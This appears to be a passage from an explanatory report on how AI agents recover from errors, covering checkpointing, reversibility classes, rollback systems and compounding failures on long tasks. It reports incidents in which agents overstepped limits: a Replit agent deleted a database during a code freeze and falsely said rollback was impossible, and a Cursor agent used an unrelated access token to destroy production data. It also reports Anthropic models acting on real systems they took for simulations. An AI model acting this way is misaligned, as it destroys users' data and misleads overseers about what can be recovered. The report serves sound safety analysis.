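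Long delays in noticing errors matter more than the average delay. If the time to notice an error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, developers notice about 63% of errors within ten days and 95% within 30. Security flaws can stay hidden for years, so 30 days is far too short for them.

The same rule applies to a mail queue. Exchange Online normally tries to deliver a message for 24 hours before returning it to the sender. The November outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and left a backlog to clear. Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours, which saved the delayed business email.

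Keeping every copy for years would take a lot of storage, but the older ones can be further apart. A company might keep hourly copies for two days, daily copies for five weeks and monthly copies for two years. That makes 107 copies, compared with 17,520 if it kept hourly copies for two years. But W grows with the age of the error. For an error made last year, the nearest clean copy may be from a month before the error.

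Restoring an old copy also discards every correct change made since. A company that restores a month-old billing database loses a month of valid payment records, unless it has a log to re-enter them from. It is often better to leave the database running and use the old copy to find and correct the affected records.

### How often to save one

Frequent checkpoints take time to save, and infrequent ones lose more work when something goes wrong. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published a formula for the best spacing when errors are obvious, such as crashes. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between crashes and W the working time between checkpoints. Saving then takes up C / W of the working time. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys W / 2 of work, and repeating that work takes up another W / 2M. The total is smallest when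 the two parts are equal, which gives

W = √(2CM)

Suppose an agent works on a long job that crashes every 30 hours on average, and saving its work takes one minute. With M at 1,800 minutes, W is √3,600, so the agent should save every 60 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then add about 3.3% to the job. Saving every half hour or every two hours would add about 4.2%, so the exact spacing is not critical. The formula is an approximation that works when the average time between crashes is much longer than the time between saves, and it leaves out restart time.

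Silent errors change the calculation. The job carries on after the error, so the agent can save a faulty state without knowing it. It therefore has to check its work before each save, which takes an additional time V. If the check fails, the agent loses the entire interval, not half of it on average, because nothing stopped the work when the error occurred. The extra time is now (V + C) / W + W / M, and the best spacing becomes

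W = √((V + C)M)

If silent errors are as frequent as the crashes were and a thorough check takes seven minutes, W is √(8 × 1,800), or 120 minutes. The agent should then save half as often as before, and checks, saves and repeated work add 13.3% to the job. A one-minute check would bring W back to 60 minutes and reduce the added time to 6.7%, so a faster check is worth having even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

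This formula is also roughly right for the earlier 100-step job, in which each step went wrong 5% of the time and a check took as much work as two steps. The mean distance between errors is 20 steps, so the formula gives √(2 × 20), or about six. The exact optimum is five or six.

So far we have assumed that the check catches every error. If it misses one in five, an agent that keeps only its latest checkpoint will overwrite its last clean state in 20% of cases. With three checkpoints, the clean state is lost only if an error gets past three checks in a row, which would happen in 0.8% of cases if the checks were independent. They usually aren't. For example, a test that never tries an amount that needs rounding will miss a rounding error every time. Extra copies, including those made by the checkpoint tools built into coding agents, therefore help only if a different check or a person finds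 the error while a clean copy still exists.

### Whether repair keeps up with more releases

Coding agents are increasing the number of changes that operators may have to reverse. Vercel's chief executive said in June 2026 that its platform handled about six million deployments a day and that agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments were previews that no customer would see. The analytics company Faros AI found that the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% in its data on 22,000 developers. In a survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-written code. But as paddo notes, neither Faros AI nor New Relic links particular changes to later failures, so their data don't prove that missing reviews caused the incidents.

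DORA's 2024 survey linked heavier AI use to slower delivery and lower stability. The 2025 survey linked it to faster delivery, but still to lower stability. Teams seem to have learned to release more with AI before they learned to do so safely, although a survey can't establish cause.

DORA's results provide no evidence that recovery is fast enough to make up for this. Its measure of delivery speed combines how often teams release, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly teams recover from a failed release. A higher score could therefore come from more frequent releases without faster recovery.

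Suppose a team makes 100 releases a week, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes an hour to repair. Users then have five hours of trouble a week. If agents triple the number of releases and 6% now fail, there are 18 failures a week instead of five. To keep the total at five hours, the team would have to repair each failure in under 17 minutes on average. Most teams in DORA's 2025 survey usually need more than an hour.

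More releases also make it harder to find the change that caused a failure. If a team releases two changes an hour and notices a failure after three hours, it has six recent changes to consider. At 200 changes an hour, it has 600. When engineers can reproduce the failure, they can narrow the search by testing a version with half of the changes, then halving the remaining candidates each time. This takes at most three tests for six changes and ten for 600, so the search grows much more slowly than the number of changes. It gets much harder if the failure appears only under live traffic or needs two of the changes together. Reversing all 600 might end the outage sooner, but it would also withdraw hundreds of sound changes, some of which may have been repairs.

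## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone

An operator can reverse a bad software release because somebody kept the old version. Agents also send emails, pay bills and delete files, and often nobody has kept anything that would undo the mistake.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the outside world. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, its earlier reasoning and the replies from its tools. Software can always return the context to an earlier state by deleting everything after a chosen point. The outside world includes files, databases, inboxes and bank accounts. Software can restore these after some actions but not others. The time and computation the agent has used are lost either way.

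Restoring only an agent's context to an earlier step can cause a new mistake. If an agent emails a customer at step 12 and then returns to step 10, the customer still has the email, but the agent's context no longer mentions it, so the agent may well send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a system called ACRFence that guards against this by keeping a record of irreversible effects.

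### Classes of reversibility

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. (Engineers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which would include deleting a file.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent can delete a file it has just created.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
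- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a reasonable price.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
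| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action counts as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. An action the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

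Take an agent that handles a supplier's invoice. It reads the invoice, corrects an amount in a spreadsheet, emails the supplier, pays, and deletes an old backup to free some space. Applying the two sets of definitions gives roughly this:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Idempotent | R0 | An option that also writes the result to a file |
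| Edit the spreadsheet | Reversible | R1 | No saved copy, or an outsider has already used the new figure |
| Email the supplier | Compensable | R4 | Holding the email in an outbox first |
| Pay the invoice | Compensable until the payment settles, then irreversible | R2 if the bank can still cancel it for a known fee, otherwise at least R3 | Scheduling the payment for later |
| Delete the backup | Irreversible | R4 | A second copy elsewhere |

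Zhai and colleagues treat the email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because the supplier can't unread it. Which classification is right depends on the mistake. A correction can fix a wrong invoice number, but it can't undo the disclosure of another supplier's bank details in an attachment. A rule based only on which tool the agent is using can't distinguish these cases, so a cautious rule has to treat every email as irreversible.

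If the backup holds the only earlier version of the spreadsheet, deleting the backup also makes the edit irreversible. The agent should therefore keep the backup until somebody has checked the spreadsheet.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for the task

If the invoice agent has one tool for each action, two of the five qualify and ρ is 0.4. If the company keeps deleted backups for a week before erasing them, three qualify and ρ rises to 0.6. Whoever sets the agent's rules can calculate ρ before the agent starts.

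The ratio is a crude guide because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage each can do. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that an agent can't freely undo. This would be right if the agent used all its tools equally often, but few agents do. With ρ at 0.4, the formula predicts at least 60 such actions in a run of 100 steps, but an agent that reads 95 files, edits two, and uses each of its other three tools once takes only three.

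Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 providers' tool servers. They put 364 of them (68%) in R0 or R1. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 (57%) in R4. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of these draft labels with an AI model's help. He agreed with only 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo, so the true share of safe tools may be lower.

### When undoing destroys other work

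Undoing a single edit by restoring an older copy of the file can discard later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague later edited another. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

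The same happened in a database. An agent created a table, and somebody added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

The researchers chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so their results don't indicate how often undoing goes wrong in practice.

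### Compensating actions and sagas

The standard method for undoing a job made of several steps comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that run for hours or days and block other programs from the records they need. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating transaction to make up for its effects. If a step fails, the database runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

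An agent booking a business trip can work in the same way. Suppose it books a flight and then a hotel, but finds that the conference is sold out. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the airline keeps a $100 fee. Until the agent cancelled, other travellers saw one fewer room available at the hotel, and one of them may have booked somewhere else. Optimistic concurrency control avoids this by making changes in private copies first, which a hotel doesn't offer.

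The order of the steps affects how much money the company can lose. If the conference ticket costs $600 and is not refundable, buying it first risks losing $600 if no flight is available. Booking the flight first risks only the $100 fee. If the flight and the conference are equally likely to be sold out, booking the flight first cuts the expected loss to a sixth.

A compensating action can fail too, for example because the hotel's cancellation page is down. The agent then needs a record of what it still has to cancel and someone to give that record to.

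When a user changes a request halfway through, the agent has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues prove that it should return to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, assuming that going back further never takes less work. They tested this rule with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps. The results were about as good as those from starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. But the tools came already labelled by class, so the agent never had to work out what it could undo.

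### Restoring the environment but keeping the lesson

Few researchers have worked on recovery for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on the information agents keep between tasks. It finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a system that restores an agent's context and files together. It saves both as a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. An agent that considers itself stuck can ask to rewind. It then picks from a list of earlier checkpoints and writes a short note on what it tried and why that failed. AgentRewind restores the chosen checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

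Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering assignments, each with a series of related requirements. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it raised the share of completed assignments from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
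| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding without restoring the files was much worse than not rewinding, likely because the agent's context then described the files as they were at the checkpoint, while the real files still contained the results of the failed attempt. Leaving out the note was also worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

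One assignment shows why rewinding can do better than continuing or starting over. An agent had to repair a software library and then build a catalogue of image files, six of them deliberately damaged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the damaged originals exactly. An agent that started over got them back on every attempt but lost its finished repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it built the catalogue, kept the repairs, and finished.

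The assignments favoured this approach because many involved operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and because the agent learned after each failed submission which requirement it had missed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of command-line tasks, the gain was only 4.4 percentage points (78.7% to 83.1%). Zhuang and colleagues also tested 50 runs that had already failed. With rewinding, 30% of them succeeded, compared with 8% when the agent tried again from where it was.

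AgentRewind depends on the agent to notice that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), adds reviews in which the same model examines the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the run looks risky. If the model finds that the run has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from before the obstacle existed, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

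Yu and colleagues also limit what the agent may remember after a rollback. The agent keeps general facts, a history of its attempts and an explanation of the last failure, but nothing about its current situation. For example, an agent that picked up a key before the rollback may remember where the key was, but must not assume it still has the key.

They compared their method with five others on text simulations of household tasks and science experiments, and on research questions that required tools. Their method had the best average with each of three models, by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points. On the research questions, one older method that only keeps notes did slightly better with the newest model (52.6% against 50.7%). On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with the full method, 70.5% with notes alone and 69.4% with rollback alone.

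All these gains come from settings where a program can save and restore everything that matters. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service.

### A deletion that only seemed irreversible

The Replit deletion mentioned earlier happened in July 2025, while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. On the ninth day of the project, it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

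The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data, according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback covers database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so it answered without knowing whether a rollback would work.

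An agent's report that something is beyond repair needs checking as much as its report that everything works. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have turned a recoverable error into a permanent loss. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent.

The deletion reached live data because the application used a single database for both development and real use. Replit has since separated the two uses. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so the same command would normally destroy only test data.

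### A deletion that nearly was

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings (date from Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*). According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

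A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. When another customer lost a volume this way on 13 April, a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on how the agent carried it out.

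According to Crane, the deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. That Saturday, drivers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

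Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reports. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the command had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS therefore didn't know the data was recoverable while it was deciding what to do. The recovery also couldn't undo the disruption to its customers that Saturday, and any bookings they had entered in the meantime would have had to be merged with the recovered data.

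Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface too. That would have been long enough here, since Crane contacted the company within ten minutes, but it would not help a customer who noticed after three days.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

The PocketOS agent was wrong about which system it was changing. Anthropic's models made a similar mistake in four cybersecurity tests, which the company assessed in September 2026. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they acted on real organisations' systems. A tester can reset everything in an isolated simulation afterwards, but nobody could do that for the systems the models reached.

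In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now considers that explanation too simple, because the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. In one test, researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 only the tool replies from its earlier run, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In another incident, a research model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

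The wrong belief was only part of the problem. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Even an honest belief that a system is a sandbox leaves a large expected loss if it might be wrong. In the earlier examples, the average error cost $2.96 in a sandbox and $6,350 in a live data migration. An agent that is 95% sure it is in the sandbox faces an average of

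0.95 × $2.96 + 0.05 × $6,350 = about $320

That is more than a hundred times the sandbox figure, so extra care that cuts the error rate by 30 percentage points would be worth $96 instead of 89 cents.

Outside monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. Anthropic believes that proper isolation, which doesn't rely on anyone's judgment, would have prevented all four incidents.

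### Reverse, delay, then get it right

A better model can't recall an email that has arrived. As Zhai and colleagues point out, reducing losses from such irreversible actions takes different tools or a different order of steps. It is usually easiest to start with actions that can be made reversible. A company can save a copy before each edit, keep deleted data for a while, and give the agent its own database. Waghmare and Sufi add that the agent should confirm the copy exists before it acts. If saving the copy fails, the action returns to its original reversibility class.

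Saving copies of files helps little in some jobs. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that the agent would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times. Saving private copies would have removed only one of those requests, because hardly any of them involved a file that the agent could restore from a copy.

When an action can't be made reversible, the agent can often delay it. It can leave an email in the outbox, schedule a payment for the evening, or buy the non-refundable ticket last. Delay helps only if something might reveal the error in the meantime. If half of an agent's wrong emails are noticed within five minutes, and half of the remainder in each five minutes after that, holding every email for 15 minutes stops seven out of eight of the wrong ones. But some messages, such as a warning about an outage, can't wait that long.

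The remaining actions have to be right the first time. They include urgent messages, payments that settle at once and the deletion of a last copy. They can't be undone, so q in the cost formula is zero and an error costs the full H. If sending a confidential file to the wrong person would do $20,000 of damage and a check cuts the chance of that from 2% to 0.5%, the check is worth $300, while ten minutes of a person's time costs about $5.60 at the average US wage. People's attention limits how much they can check. In Waghmare and Sufi's data, only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an approval request. Making more actions reversible, or delaying them until one person can review several together, leaves people more time to check the rest.

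## Why errors accumulate in long tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake that nobody corrects. Correcting more mistakes lets the agent work longer before one goes uncorrected. How much longer depends partly on whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. If the agent repairs nothing, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. If it repairs 80% of its errors, only one step in 500 leaves a lasting error, and the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 81.9%. At the same repair rate, the chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 13.5%.

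Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

Their formula leaves out repair, but it still works if repaired steps are counted as successes in p. For the agent with a 1% error rate, the formula gives the last column of this table.

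| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 80% | 81.9% | 13.5% | 346 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 |

Raising the recovery rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of lasting errors, which doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Making half as many errors in the first place would do the same. A lasting error doesn't always make the task fail, since the agents Duan and colleagues studied completed some tasks despite one.

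The table's figures are based on a constant error rate and independent errors. Real agents can do better or worse than these figures.

Agents complete more long tasks if their errors cluster in certain tasks than if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its 100-step tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but without any repair it completes 57% of the tasks, compared with 36.6% if every step had a 1% chance of error.

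Agents complete fewer long tasks if their error rate rises as the task goes on. If a single error fails the task, an agent that errs on 1% of its first 50 steps and 2% of the next 50 completes 22% of its tasks. A team that measured the error rate only on short tasks would assume 1% throughout and expect 36.6%.

Errors that cause further errors matter most in tasks that rely on repair, because each additional error is another that the agent might miss. When a single error is fatal, later errors make no difference because the task has already failed.

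### A half-life for AI agents

Researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent a 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in an expert's working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a very simple model fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life like that of a radioactive substance, and for a task of length t

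chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as a day's work, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long.

Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with the 6% that a constant failure rate would predict. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, although Ord noted that averaging people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

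Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It is known as a Weibull curve, and it adds a parameter k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, typically near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent's failure rate four hours into a task is 57% of its rate after one hour.

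| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So Ord's original model underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. The short tasks may matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on repair. An agent that seemed to fail one short task in 14 would really fail about one in six.

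### Why the failure rate seems to fall

One possible explanation for the falling failure rate is that an agent that gets through the difficult early part of a task, fixing mistakes as it goes, is less likely to fail later. But the rate would also seem to fall if tasks simply differed in difficulty.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and half are unfamiliar. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work in a familiar task, and a 10% chance in an unfamiliar one. It therefore completes half of its one-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, we would expect it to complete 6% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 33%, almost all of them familiar. The difference comes from the mix of tasks, since the agent's reliability within any one task stays the same from hour to hour.

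*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves in general can't separate a change within each task from differences between tasks, because they combine results from different tasks. Demographers have long known about this problem from studies of human lifespans, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Running the same task many times and recording what happens at each step would give better evidence.

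Some evidence counts against recovery as the main explanation. According to Ord, k hardly changed as models improved, and the gains came from a failure rate that was lower throughout the task. Yet on the desktop tasks described earlier, the newer of two Claude models recovered from a much larger share of its errors. If recovery determined k, better recovery should have lowered it. This argument is weak because the desktop tasks were very different from METR's.

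*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a researcher with experience at METR, suggests that long tasks also require more judgment, more specialised knowledge and better time management than short ones. METR also avoids long tasks that divide easily into short ones, so a ten-hour task in its collection is not ten one-hour tasks in a row, which weakens Ord's original explanation. According to the essay, random failures at each step are part of the problem, but a simple version of this account can't explain why models have different time horizons in different fields.

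How closely to watch an agent depends on which explanation is correct. If agents get better at recovering from errors as they work, one that has worked well for three hours needs less supervision than it did at the start. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, three good hours are evidence that this task suits the agent, but the agent's risk of failing in the next hour is the same as when it started.

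### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

When mistakes have serious consequences, a 50% chance of success is of little use. But estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time depend heavily on the curve used to model how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's.

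Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he regards the 99% horizon as very uncertain. The Weibull curve can't be right for very short tasks. With the human k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second.

To measure the 99% horizon directly, a tester would need to see an agent complete about 300 similar tasks without a failure before being 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. Even the 50% horizon is hard to measure for strong models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long a person would take on them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and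 colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make it less accurate, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so carrying an old mistake forward did not count as a new one.

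All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so a small constant error rate can't explain the result.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer context alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when the long history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

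Errors may accumulate because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way. After a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of the reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the context may also have helped, because they then worked out each sum afresh.

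Most current agents use reasoning models, so they are probably less prone to this problem than the other models in the experiment. But in a list of sums, an earlier mistake is no good reason to make another. If a coding agent misreads a requirement at step 10, it has good reason to make step 50 consistent with that misreading, and thinking harder about step 50 may not help.

Sinha and colleagues also examined published records of failed runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They estimated that the agent had repeated or built on its earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

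### Code that works but is hard to extend

A coding agent can start with an empty context and still inherit its earlier mistakes, because they are in its files. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, which it calls checkpoints. At each stage, the agent starts with a fresh context, receives a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code. It never sees the tests.

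In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. If the agent writes rules for Python into every part of its first version, that version can pass all its tests, because the tests don't measure how much work the next change will take. But at the next stage the agent has to find and change each of those parts. If it had kept the rules for each language in one place, it could have added the new languages there.

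No agent completed a whole problem. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one uncorrected mistake can make an agent fail every later stage. As of November 2026, newer models had scored only slightly higher, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*.

| Model | Passed all tests, including earlier ones | Passed all of the stage's own tests | Passed the core tests | Erosion |
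|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only three stages out of 196 in the first column. The core tests cover what the specification describes or shows directly. The others include unusual cases that the agent has to work out for itself, so a low score doesn't mean the program is useless.

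The last column, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity is in complicated functions. Orlanski and colleagues score each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths.

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with three paths and 16 lines, and one large function with 12 paths and 100 lines. The small functions contribute 10 × 3 × √16 = 120 and the large one contributes 12 × √100 = 120. The large function accounts for half the total, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds every new feature to the large function until it has 25 paths and 144 lines, its contribution rises to 300 and erosion rises to 0.71. Something similar happened when Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a problem with eight stages. The program's main function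 grew from 38 lines to 240, with the same pair of branches repeated for seven different options.

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects over their histories. The comparison is rough because each stage of an agent's run adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while many human commits make small changes to a large, established one.

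Erosion might not cause the agents' failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad coding habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which the agent passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. On average, such instructions made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline that followed.

### Hidden errors or poor structure

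Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had produced in the earlier tasks.

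The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. In one case, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly in the first task, then reused the faulty logic in the second and failed that too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

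Most of the damage came from errors the agents had left in earlier versions. Two thirds of the agent-written starting versions already failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from those versions ended with every test passing. When the starting version passed all earlier tests and the new task was not already solved, the agents did at least as well as they did with the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

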